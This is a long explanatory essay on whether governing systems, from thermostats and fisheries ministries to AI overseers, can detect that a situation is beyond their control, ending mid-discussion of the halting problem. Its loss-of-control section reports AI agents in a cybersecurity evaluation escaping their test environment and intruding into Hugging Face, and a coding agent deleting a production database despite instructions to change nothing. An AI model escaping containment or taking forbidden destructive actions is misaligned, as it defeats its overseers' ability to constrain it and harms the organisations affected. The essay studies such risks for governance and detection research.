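# Can a governing system tell when a situation is beyond its control? Detection and the limits of governability

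## What does it mean for a situation to be beyond a governing system's control?

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches on a heater when the room is too cold. On a freezing night with the window open, the heater runs constantly and the room keeps cooling. The thermostat is working correctly, but heat leaves the room faster than the heater supplies it, so the temperature is beyond the thermostat's control. An ordinary thermostat cannot detect this, so it keeps the heater on as it would if the room were about to get warm.

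Ministries, regulators, autopilots and companies that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) can all end up in the same position as the thermostat. Engineers, scholars of public administration and AI researchers have each asked, in their own terms, whether such a system can detect in time that a situation is beyond its control. The most general terms come from the study of fisheries.

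### Governability

*Limits of governability* (Jentoft, 2007) describes fishery management as a relationship between two systems. The governing system consists of institutions and the instruments they use, such as a ministry and its quotas. The system-to-be-governed has a natural part, the fish and their ecosystem, and a social part, the people who live off them and the political coalitions those people form. A ministry cannot control cod directly, so to halt a decline in the stock it has to work through the fishers. Its plan can fail because the fishers do not comply, or because the cod do not recover even when the fishers comply.

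Governability is how far a given governing system can steer a given system-to-be-governed. In interactive governance theory, the school to which Jentoft belongs, it depends on both systems and how they interact. So it makes little sense to call a coast ungovernable without saying by whom. A village cooperative whose members know every boat may easily govern a stretch of shore that a distant ministry cannot.

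Jentoft names four properties that make a fishery or a coast hard to govern. Diversity means conditions differ from place to place, so one rule fits few places. Complexity means the parts depend on one another, so a measure aimed at one species also affects its predators. Dynamics means the system changes, sometimes fast and irreversibly, and often with a lag between cause and effect. Vulnerability means damage may be permanent. Lag and permanence make detection hard, because a stock can be past saving while the catch figures still look normal. A governing system can try to match these properties by becoming more varied and flexible, but Jentoft warns that it may then become ungovernable too.

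The idea goes back to the Dutch political scientist Jan Kooiman. According to Song, Johnsen and Morrison's *Reconstructing Governability*, he argued in 1993 that governability is a permanent balancing act between governing needs (what the system-to-be-governed requires of whoever steers it) and governing capacities. On this view, a governor can lose control even if its capacities stay the same, because the needs can grow. A ministry may keep the same staff, boats and laws for a decade and still fall behind because the fleet it governs has doubled. If it checked only its own staff, boats and laws, it would find nothing wrong, as with the thermostat.

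In the same year the sociologist Renate Mayntz gave a narrower definition: "the possibility to intervene in a goal-directed way" with the instruments available to the central authorities. This definition is easier to test, because one can state the goal, list the instruments, and check whether any of them moves the system towards the goal. It is less useful than Kooiman's balance for explaining why the result changes over time, and it covers only the central authorities' perspective.

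Neither definition includes a way to measure whether a situation meets it. Fisheries researchers have built a four-stage assessment of governability, which starts with how intractable the problem is and ends with the quality of interactions between governors and governed. Song and colleagues report that existing studies cover only one or two of its steps or criteria, and that nobody has explained how to combine the results into an overall measure. If researchers cannot produce that measure, a ministry with less time in the middle of a fishing season will not have it either, and will have to judge from partial signs. Song and colleagues also object to drawing the line between governor and governed in advance, since an island community that manages its own reef is both. The objection carries less weight where the two are separate, as with a regulator and a refinery, but it is part of a wider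 dispute over whether governability exists independently of governing or is created by it.

### Authority, knowledge and means

Jentoft lists several limits on governing. A governing system may have too little knowledge or lack the tools, and some parts of what it governs may be out of reach, for instance because they refuse to be governed. He suggests strengthening the governing system with mandates, legal instruments, money and intellectual resources. Most of these limits and remedies concern a lack of authority, knowledge or means.

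A situation can be beyond a governing system's control because the system lacks authority, knowledge or means. A head teacher who watches cars speed past the school gate every morning knows the danger and the remedy, and a new speed-limit sign would cost very little, but only the council may put one up. A doctor whose patient's symptoms fit no illness she recognises is free to prescribe any drug, and the pharmacy stocks them all, but she doesn't know which to choose. A fire chief has full legal command of the scene and understands how the fire will spread, but he has two engines for a hillside that needs twenty.

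Sorting the cases is useful because a remedy for one kind does not work for another. A bigger budget would not help the head teacher, who needs to take the matter to the council, and the fire chief's problem would remain even with a wider mandate.

The gaps also differ in how easily a governor can find them. It can usually look up the limits of its authority, because someone has written them down. It can find a shortage of means by comparing what it has with what the situation requires. Gaps in knowledge are harder to find, because a governor may not know that it is missing something. A doctor who has made the wrong diagnosis, for example, may feel about as confident as she would if it were right.

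Real cases do not always fit a single category. A ministry may have full jurisdiction over a fleet that ignores it, which could be classed as a lack of authority or a lack of means of enforcement.

### Detection, recognition and response

Even when there are clear signs that a governing system has reached the limit of its control, the people who need to know don't automatically find out. Detection requires a person or instrument to register a sign of trouble. Recognition requires those with the power to act to understand that the sign means control is failing or gone. Response then requires them to stop the situation, contain it, or pass it to someone better placed to handle it.

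Suppose a smoke alarm goes off at night. If the family blames burnt toast and goes back to sleep, detection has worked but they have failed to recognize the fire. If they understand that the house is on fire but cannot open the back door, only the response has failed. A response can also happen without recognition. A circuit breaker cuts the current before anyone understands what is wrong, which works because an electrician decided beforehand how much current was too much.

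In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) divide any control loop into much the same parts: sensing, decision-making and intervention. They describe how each can fail. Sensing fails through bias, measurements that are too coarse, or indicators that lag behind events. Decision-making fails through paralysis or rigidity. Intervention fails when the action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

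The thermostat shows that even a sound feedback loop is not enough to detect lost control. Its loop responds to the temperature of the room. To detect that the room is beyond its control, it would need another loop that monitors how well the heating works, such as a timer that trips when the heater has been on for six hours and the room is no warmer. Much of the difficulty in detecting lost control lies in building that extra loop and getting someone to attend to it.

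An incident in July 2026 shows that the stages are separate in practice. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times, the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, issued a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In a passage quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel lists monitoring and response as separate layers that failed, alongside network isolation and credential handling.

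Repairing one layer does not change the others. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) observes that the laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after that summer's escapes, but argues that the ability to detect loss of control still lags behind what AI systems can do.

However a governing system gets from a sign to an action, it ends up treating the situation either as one it can govern or as one it cannot, and it may be right or wrong in each case. The table uses a fire crew as the example.

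| | The crew treats the fire as governable | The crew treats the fire as beyond its control |
|---|---|---|
| **The fire is governable** | Ordinary steering: the crew fights the fire and puts it out | False alarm: the crew withdraws from a fire it could have put out |
| **The fire is not governable** | Missed detection: the crew stays to fight a fire that will overrun it | Justified response: the crew withdraws, clears the area and calls for help |

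The two errors differ in the harm they do and in what the crew learns from them. A crew that fights a hopeless fire finds out that it was hopeless, but a crew that withdraws too early may never learn that it could have controlled the fire, because the fire burns on just as a hopeless one would. The report will then record the withdrawal as a sound decision.

Jentoft remarks that governors typically assume they can control a fishery or coast, given enough information and effective measures. This assumption makes them more likely to miss that a situation is beyond their control. Jentoft cites colleagues who would rather start from the opposite assumption, that lack of control is normal and the governor's job is to build resilience.

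The rows of the table are simplified, since governability comes in degrees. Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who has it and at what level. The crew may have lost control of the hillside while the regional fire service, which has a firebreak and forty engines further down, can accept that loss and still control the fire.

### Loss of control over AI

Writers on AI seldom use the word "governability". They write about "loss of control" instead, and they disagree about what it covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a usable definition in other safety-critical industries and did not find one. In aviation the phrase can describe an aircraft that has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. They found barely more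 agreement in the AI literature.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a loss of control has to be lasting. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but does not require the loss to be lasting.

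Stix and colleagues use an example to show how much the Code's and the Report's definitions differ. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The event fits the Code's definition because the agent's users had plainly failed to direct it reliably, but it does not fit the Report's because regaining control was simple.

The definitions also differ on severity, but they divide along different lines. In a 2025 report on emergency preparedness, RAND, a US research organisation, describes human oversight that "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". RAND's definition therefore includes harm, or at least the prospect of it, but does not mention the chance of recovery. The Code's wording sets no minimum level of harm. A bill that Senators Hawley and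 Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate is looser still. The behaviours it lists include acting contrary to instructions and operating outside the intended scope, which would cover many ordinary software faults.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for its September brief, defines loss of control much as the Code does. Control is lost when humans cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Panel refers to a system that acts, whereas the Code refers to a model, which fits the Panel's finding that the governance problem is moving from models to agents. The definition does not require the loss to be permanent or the damage to be large. The Panel treats severe loss of control as a further possibility, but does not predict it or give it a probability or date.

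Whether anyone lost control in July 2026 therefore depends on the definition. In November, Hindustan Times reported Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The Panel's page for its brief presents the incident only as a warning of one possible route to losing control, although the Panel's own definition seems to cover the incident itself, since nobody was directing or constraining the agents for some days. The incident does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people did stop it.

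The choice of definition matters a great deal to anyone building an alarm. If control is lost only when there is no way back, an alarm that sounds at the moment of loss is useless, so it needs to detect the approach to that point. Control engineers define the point precisely as the edge of the recoverable set, the states from which some available action can still keep the system within its limits. If every failure to direct a system reliably counts as a loss of control, an alarm can sound in time to help, but it will sound very often. Stix and colleagues worry that such frequent alarms could teach policymakers to ignore the term.

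They grade losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cause some harm, up to about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

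The grades are useful vocabulary, but the evidence for them is thin. Stix and colleagues wanted to plot severity against persistence but lacked the data, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. As a result, the plot cannot show a loss that is small but permanent, or one that is ruinous but ends within an hour. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, so none falls under "Deviation", the grade to which the wiped database would belong.

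*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts in which loss of control may not happen on any particular date. In passive loss of control, people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight, and the AI system does nothing to resist them. In accumulative loss of control, small dependencies and weaknesses build up over years until something triggers a loss of control.

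Barrett and colleagues take their criterion from safety engineering. Control is lost when a system operates outside its safety constraints, which can happen even while every component behaves as its designers intended. A monitor can at least check limits that people set in advance, but this helps only if they set the right ones. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would carry over to AI systems that match or surpass human abilities in general.

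In a 2026 proposal, Chin and colleagues object that the literature discusses loss of control at length without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, and success must not come down to chance, so nobody controls a lottery win. Control in this sense depends on whether people can still achieve what they set out to do, and having control over the AI system itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some control, even though no AI system has escaped or taken control. By this definition, loss of control is old, common, and possible with AI far below superintelligence.

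The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, as discussed by Chin and colleagues, hold that control over a social system is a fantasy because outsiders can only disturb it, never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that this is largely a difference of framing, since Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, which is close to what Chin and colleagues call control.

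A more practical difficulty is that the definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to whoever sets the goal and to the context. It also treats the ability to revise goals as part of being in control. This is sensible, since a governor needs to be able to change its aims, but it makes it easy for a failing institution to pass its own test. A fisheries ministry that lowers its target for the fish stock each time it misses could keep reporting that it is in control even as the stock falls to very low levels.

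## How much warning does a controller need, and how much can it get?

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second, a little over 100 km/h, down a lane too narrow to swerve in. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second, so it needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. If a wall stands 60 metres ahead, the car will hit it at about 13 m/s even if the driver brakes immediately. The driver has already lost control, although the car is undamaged and every gauge gives a normal reading.

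A driver needs a warning while braking can still work. How early it must come depends on the car, the road and her reactions, and whether she gets it that early depends on how clearly the danger shows in what she can see. For simple systems, mathematicians and engineers have worked out how much warning is needed and how much is available, and their results put limits on what any governing system can expect.

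### The recoverable set

Engineers describe a system by its state, the numbers that matter for what it does next. For the car, these are its speed and its distance from the wall. At speed v the car needs v²/12 metres to stop, so the recoverable states are those with more distance than that. Together they form the recoverable set.

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin gave the idea its general form in 1991. His "viability kernel" is the set of starting points from which some course of action can keep a system within its limits indefinitely. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this to a lake and the farm beside it. From some starting points within the limits, even the most severe control cannot keep the lake and farm within them.

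The same problem arises in public health. In *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* (2015), an authority fumigates to keep the number of infected people under a cap. The kernel is the set of starting infection levels from which some fumigation policy succeeds. An outbreak can be well under the cap today but already outside the kernel, because later infections will exceed the cap whatever the authority does. An authority that only compares today's cases with the cap will then wrongly conclude that it is in control.

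The kernel shrinks when the controller is unsure how the world will behave. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines a stricter version, in which a single strategy has to work in every scenario considered. Suppose a wet road cuts the car's braking to 4 m/s², which increases its stopping distance from 75 metres to 112.5. A driver who cannot tell whether the road is wet has to treat 112.5 metres as the limit, even when the road is dry.

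Delay also shrinks the recoverable set. If one second passes before the brakes take effect, the car travels 30 metres in that time, and the stopping distance on a dry road rises to 105 metres. Detection, recognition and response all have to fit into the time before the car leaves the recoverable set. With the wall 120 metres away, the driver has 1.5 seconds before the brakes must take effect. Suppose she takes half a second to see the wall, half a second to realise that she must stop, and 0.7 seconds to move her foot and press the pedal. These delays add up to 1.7 seconds, so she hits the wall at about 8 m/s.

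One line of algebra gives the edge of the recoverable set for a car. Nobody knows the equations for a fishery or an economy well enough to calculate the edge, and for some kinds of system no algorithm can compute it even from exact equations. In practice, a governing system has to estimate where the edge is and leave room for error.

### Controllability and observability

Students of control engineering usually learn two older concepts first, controllability and observability. A system is controllable if its inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if a record of its inputs and measurements is enough to work out its state. The standard definition of controllability sets no limit on the size of the inputs, so by that definition a car with weak brakes is as controllable as one with strong brakes. The recoverable set takes the strength of the brakes into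 account, which makes it more useful for deciding when to give up or call for help.

Without observability, a monitor can fail whatever its settings. Borrowers may take one to three years to repay a loan or default on it, so a lender with an automated credit-scoring model has to judge the model in the meantime by indirect signs, such as the mix of applicants and the scores they receive. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four such monitors on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. The monitors detected the change when he altered the applicants' characteristics, but their readings stayed the same when he altered only the link between those characteristics and repayment, so that the same applicants had different outcomes.

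That result follows from the design, since none of the monitors uses repayment data. More sensitive thresholds would not help. The lender would need a different measurement, such as early missed payments, or have to wait for the loans to mature.

### How much must a controller know and do?

In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on regulation that depends only on counting. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* presents it as a game on a table with nine rows and three columns. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and no outcome appears twice in the same column.

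The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. If he always plays the same column, the nine rows give nine different outcomes. If he uses all three columns, he can get the same outcome in at most three rows, once from each column, so the nine rows still give at least three different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

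The law is arithmetic, so no invention can overturn it, but it depends heavily on the rule about columns. An online entry, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, objects that a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Ashby had partly allowed for such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by a factor of k. One of his examples is a tortoise's shell, which handles bites, blows and falling stones without varying its response.

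Applying the law to a ministry therefore requires counting the disturbances that need different responses, and nobody has that list in advance. A ministry with three policy instruments may manage well for years because most of its problems respond to the same one. It learns that it needed a fourth instrument when a new kind of problem arrives that the three can't handle.

Ashby also concluded that a regulator cannot remove more disturbance than it can carry information about. Control theorists later worked out the exact limit for systems that grow without bound if left alone. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a quantity that is multiplied by a factor *a* at every step and also receives a random disturbance. At each step, a sensor sends the controller one of *M* possible messages, and the controller subtracts a correction.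 To keep the quantity from growing without bound, *M* must be at least the whole-number part of *a*, plus one.

To control a quantity that doubles each step, a controller needs three possible messages, and one bit can distinguish only two. If the controller knows that the quantity lies somewhere in an interval of width w, doubling stretches the interval to 2w, and a yes-or-no message cuts it back to w. Each random disturbance then adds a little width that no message removes, so the controller's uncertainty grows forever.

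One bit per step is enough if the quantity grows by a factor of less than 2 per step. If the growth factor is 1.5 and no disturbance is larger than B, one bit per step can eventually keep the quantity within 4B of the target. At a growth factor of 1.9, the guaranteed range widens to 20B, and at 2 there is no guarantee.

The general version is the data-rate theorem, which *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews. The number of bits per step must exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the unstable parts' growth factors. If one part doubles each step and another quadruples, the system needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Parts that die away by themselves add nothing to the sum.

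These minimums are low. If a problem doubles daily and the controller gets weekly reports, the problem grows 128-fold between reports, and under the theorem the controller needs just over seven bits a week. Any written report contains far more than that, but it doesn't help if it describes the wrong quantity or arrives after the week the controller needed it.

Kostina and colleagues' method gives the controller only one bit at a time, but it reserves some of those bits for checking whether control has failed, a check that the thermostat in the previous section lacked. Most of the time, the bit gives the controller the direction of the error. At regular intervals, the sensor instead uses the bit to report whether the quantity is still inside the range that the controller assumes. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the quantity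 again.

### Why unstable systems leave little margin

The data-rate theorem sets no limit on the size of a correction, but real corrections have a maximum. Even without random knocks, the quantity that doubles each step can escape control if the controller can subtract at most 1 each time. From a starting value of 0.9, the controller can bring it back to zero within a few steps. From 1.1, it grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and so on, even with the largest correction at every step. The recoverable set ends at 1, and when the quantity starts just above that, the controller sees a small error that grows slowly at first.

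The control engineer Gunter Stein lectured on such systems in 1989 under the title *Respect the Unstable*. In the published text, Stein (2003) points out that when control is limited, a large enough disturbance will always carry an unstable system beyond recovery. This is true whether the limit is on how far the controls can move or on how fast. Stein cites a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter that crashed on landing in February 1989. Investigators had not published final conclusions when he spoke, but press reports attributed the crash to control software that became unstable when the aircraft's control surfaces could not move fast enough.

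Feedback suppresses disturbances at some frequencies and amplifies them at others, even when the disturbances are small. The engineer Hendrik Bode found that the suppression and amplification are linked. Let s be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency, so that s is below 1 where feedback suppresses the disturbance. For a stable system, the logarithm of s added up over all frequencies is zero, whatever the controller. For an unstable system, the total is positive and equals π times the sum of the rates at which its unstable parts grow.

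Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. In theory the designer could spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, but sensors, computers and motors behave predictably only up to some frequency, called the available bandwidth, so the dirt has to fit below it. If the designer spreads it evenly there, the amplification is e^(πp/Ω), where p is the growth rate and Ω is the bandwidth.

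This explains why people can balance a broomstick on a hand but not a pencil. A shorter stick falls faster, with a growth rate of √(g/L), where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein puts the bandwidth of a human balancer at about 2 cycles per second, or 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12.5 radians per second, the formula gives an amplification of about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.8 for a 25-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. With an amplification of 12, even a small error in the person's movements can make the stick fall.

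The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, came close to this limit. In some flight conditions, an upward tilt of its nose grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about 0.12 seconds. The bending of its body and the speed of its computers limited the bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, but Stein's calculation allowed at most about 35.

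Several design teams looked for an acceptable controller and did not find one, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption from the rules. The teams relied on automated design methods that hid the limit, so they agreed on the limit only late in the project, after heated arguments. But they could have used Bode's result to calculate the shortfall before designing any controller, from two numbers about the aircraft and one about the performance its designers wanted.

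Stein's rule of thumb is that the bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. The X-29's ratio was below seven. The theory covers machines with known equations, and nobody has measured the bandwidth of a government ministry. But any governing system can attempt the comparison the theory rests on, between how fast a problem grows and how fast the system can observe and act on it.

### How soon can a detector notice a change?

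The X-29's designers knew from the start that their aircraft was unstable. A monitor watching for the onset of trouble must also distinguish real changes from normal variation. An odd reading may be chance, and waiting for more readings leaves less time to respond.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart proposed that factories raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) explains that this rule can be very slow to catch small changes because it ignores all earlier measurements. E. S. Page later proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive measurements.

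The monitor needs a description of normal readings and another of readings after the change. It gives each new reading a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is under the second description than under the first. It adds each score to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would otherwise be negative. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. The reset prevents a long normal period from building up a negative total that later evidence would first have to cancel.

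Suppose a machine's readings average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 0.5. About 31 per cent of normal readings are above 0.5, so a single high reading is weak evidence of a fault. The score for a reading x is 0.5x − 0.125. The total stays near zero before the fault, when the scores average −0.125, and climbs afterwards, when they average +0.125.

That average of 0.125 measures how much evidence each reading carries, in units called nats. Statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two descriptions. It determines how fast any detector can work. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable detection delay is about

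ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ (information per reading).

Lorden judged each detector by its worst case over all possible moments of change and all possible earlier readings. He showed that CUSUM comes as close to this limit as possible when false alarms become very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at every false-alarm rate.

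If the factory accepts one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the formula gives a rough delay of 9.21 ÷ 0.125, or about 74 readings. A finer approximation puts CUSUM's delay nearer 50. With one reading a day, the fault would run for seven to eleven weeks before the alarm, and no other algorithm could shorten the worst case.

Under the formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 18 readings to the delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. Halving the size of the fault quadruples the delay, because the information in each reading is proportional to the square of that size. A governing system that wants earlier warning will therefore usually gain more from better measurement than from a lower alarm threshold.

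All this assumes that the readings are independent and that their distribution after the change is known. The usual measure of delay also treats every step of delay as equally harmful, which is wrong for a problem that grows. Halme and Koivunen describe Vincent Poor's variant of CUSUM for cases where each step of delay does more harm than the last, such as failures that cascade through a power grid.

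In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a preprint, the independent researcher Itkin (2026) found that detectors took much longer than the theoretical minimum to notice when a language model began making things up partway through an answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Itkin estimated that the clues available at each token carry about 3.5 nats of information. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula then gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. On a test set of 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained invented material, the best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens.

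Those figures count only the cases the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. When Itkin included the misses, the delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. He attributes most of the shortfall to the detectors' scores, which used less than a quarter of the information he estimated the clues contain. But the 1.3-token limit may be too optimistic. Itkin derived it from a simple statistical model of the clues, and a CUSUM detector built on the same model took 41 tokens.

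### When most alarms are false

Accuracy figures for detectors can mislead when the event they look for is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real losses of control and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal cases, and that one case in 10,000 is a real loss of control. In a million cases, the detector catches 99 of the 100 real losses but also raises about 9,999 false alarms, so only about one in 100 of its alarms is real.

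A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught all 100 real cases, only about one alarm in 100 would be real, because there are so many normal cases to set off false alarms. To make half the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000 normal cases.

A second check can filter out false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. After both checks, about 98 real cases and 100 false ones remain, so roughly half the alarms are real. But independent checks are hard to find. Two monitors that read the same sensor, or two officials who rely on the same report, tend to be wrong together. A second check also takes time, which shortens the warning available.

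Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. Itkin points out that an answer of 120 tokens gives a detector 120 chances to misfire. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per token, and with independent errors, about 70 per cent of sound answers would set it off at least once. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of answers, the detector can misfire on only about one token in 10,000. A monitor that watches thousands of machines or ministries at once has the same problem, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

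How sensitive an alarm should be depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed detection would each do. If a false alarm leads to a minute's inspection and a missed detection leads to the destruction of a city, a governing system may reasonably accept 99 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm leads to evacuating the city, the system cannot accept that many, and it needs a less disruptive first response, such as a closer look, before it orders an evacuation.

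### Early-warning signals and the Atlantic circulation

CUSUM works best when people know what trouble looks like, which they do not for an event that has not happened since measurements began, such as the collapse of an ocean current. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Governance and complexity* summarises a 2008 article in which Andreas Duit and Victor Galaz argue that abrupt shifts are more common than governance scholars assume, and that many forms of governance fail to detect them.

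Some researchers hope to detect an approaching tipping point without knowing what lies beyond it. They rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as it comes close to losing its stability. Similarly, as a bowl gradually flattens, a marble inside it takes longer to roll back after each nudge and wanders further from the centre.

The standard equation for this is dx/dt = −(x² + μ), where μ is an outside pressure that slowly rises. While μ is negative, the system has a resting point at x = √(−μ) and returns to it at a rate of 2√(−μ). When μ reaches zero, the resting point vanishes and the system runs away. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation.

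As μ rises from −1 to −0.01, the rate of return falls from 2 to 0.2. Under small random disturbances, the variance of x then grows tenfold, and its autocorrelation (the correlation between readings one unit of time apart) rises from about 0.14 to 0.82. Both are easy to calculate from a series of measurements, without a detailed model of the system. If the method worked reliably, it would warn a governing system as it neared the edge of the recoverable set, when a warning is most useful.

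The Atlantic overturning circulation is the most prominent test. It carries warm, salty water north near the surface, where the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Because salt helps the water sink, a weaker flow brings less salt north, which may weaken the flow further and could produce a tipping point. Niklas Boers reported early-warning signals in historical observations in 2021. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen forecast a date for the collapse. They fitted a model of a random process approaching a saddle-node bifurcation to a proxy record of the circulation's strength, then extrapolated. A machine-written review of the evidence, reproduced in *InternAgent-1.5* (2026), a paper on automated research, gives their central estimate as 2057 and their 95 per cent range as 2025 to 2095.

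Much of the dispute is over whether such records show slowing down at all. Critics cited in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a climate assessment, argue that red noise could produce the same signals without any tipping point. Red noise is random variation in which each value tends to stay near the last. If the disturbances become more persistent, readings of the circulation will too, however stable the circulation is.

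Lohmann's *Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that slowing down appears only in certain directions of a complicated system, so researchers can easily measure the wrong thing. In several climate models, the volume of water the circulation carries gives no early warning of a collapse, although it seems the obvious quantity to watch. In studies of one simulated collapse, significant falls in variability were about as common across regions and variables as significant rises, and someone who searches through enough of them will find a rise somewhere.

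The signals may also come too late. The theory assumes that the pressure rises slowly enough for the system to stay close to its resting point, but greenhouse gas concentrations are rising fast compared with changes in the deep ocean. Lohmann simulated the equation above 10,000 times with μ rising from −1 to 1 at a steady pace. Across all the runs together, variance and autocorrelation rose sharply just before the collapse, but long after μ had passed zero. A real observer has only one run and must first remove its underlying trend. The remaining signal is much weaker.

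A late signal can still be useful, because the system can take a long time to collapse after its resting point has vanished. The AI-assisted assessment cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which up to 1,300 years passed between the threshold and the collapse of the circulation. If people could reverse the pressure during that time, the circulation might recover. Passing the threshold puts the system outside the recoverable set only if the pressure stays where it is, so the edge of that set depends on how fast governments could lower greenhouse gas concentrations. But Lohmann warns that the length of the delay is essentially unpredictable, which makes it risky to count on.

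In simulations, the method performs poorly at long range. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records that ended in collapse with 50,000 that did not. From 200 years before the collapse until shortly before it, the standard indicators did not differ detectably between the two groups. The test was hard because random shocks and rapid change caused some of the collapses, and slowing down need not precede those. The same causes may affect the real Atlantic.

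A government that received a correct warning would still not know what was about to happen. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) uses a simple model with two regions where water sinks, each of which can shut down separately. As the model approached each tipping point, different measurements gave different trends. This made it hard to tell when a collapse would follow or whether it would be partial or full, and a government would prepare very differently for the two.

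Lohmann describes the result as a catch-22. The signals are attractive because they are generic and need no detailed model. But because they are generic, they cannot distinguish a catastrophe from a minor rearrangement, and predicting which is coming requires the detailed model that researchers hoped to do without. Researchers also cannot check the method against earlier collapses caused by human activity, because there have been none. He would still use the signals as one line of evidence if researchers first use realistic models and physical theory to decide which quantity to measure, and then find the signal in that quantity. For now, he doubts that anyone can distinguish an approaching large-scale collapse from a gradual, reversible change with useful certainty.

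## Do mathematical proofs rule out reliable detection?

The limits in the previous section come from noise, delay and weak controls. A monitor that checks a computer program may face a different limit, even though it can read the whole program before anyone runs it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, even with the full text and unlimited time. Some researchers argue that whether an AI system will cause harm is one of those questions.

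### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose a programmer claims to have written a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. A sceptic can use the checker to build a new program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to test whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the checker outputs "yes" and stops if it outputs "no".

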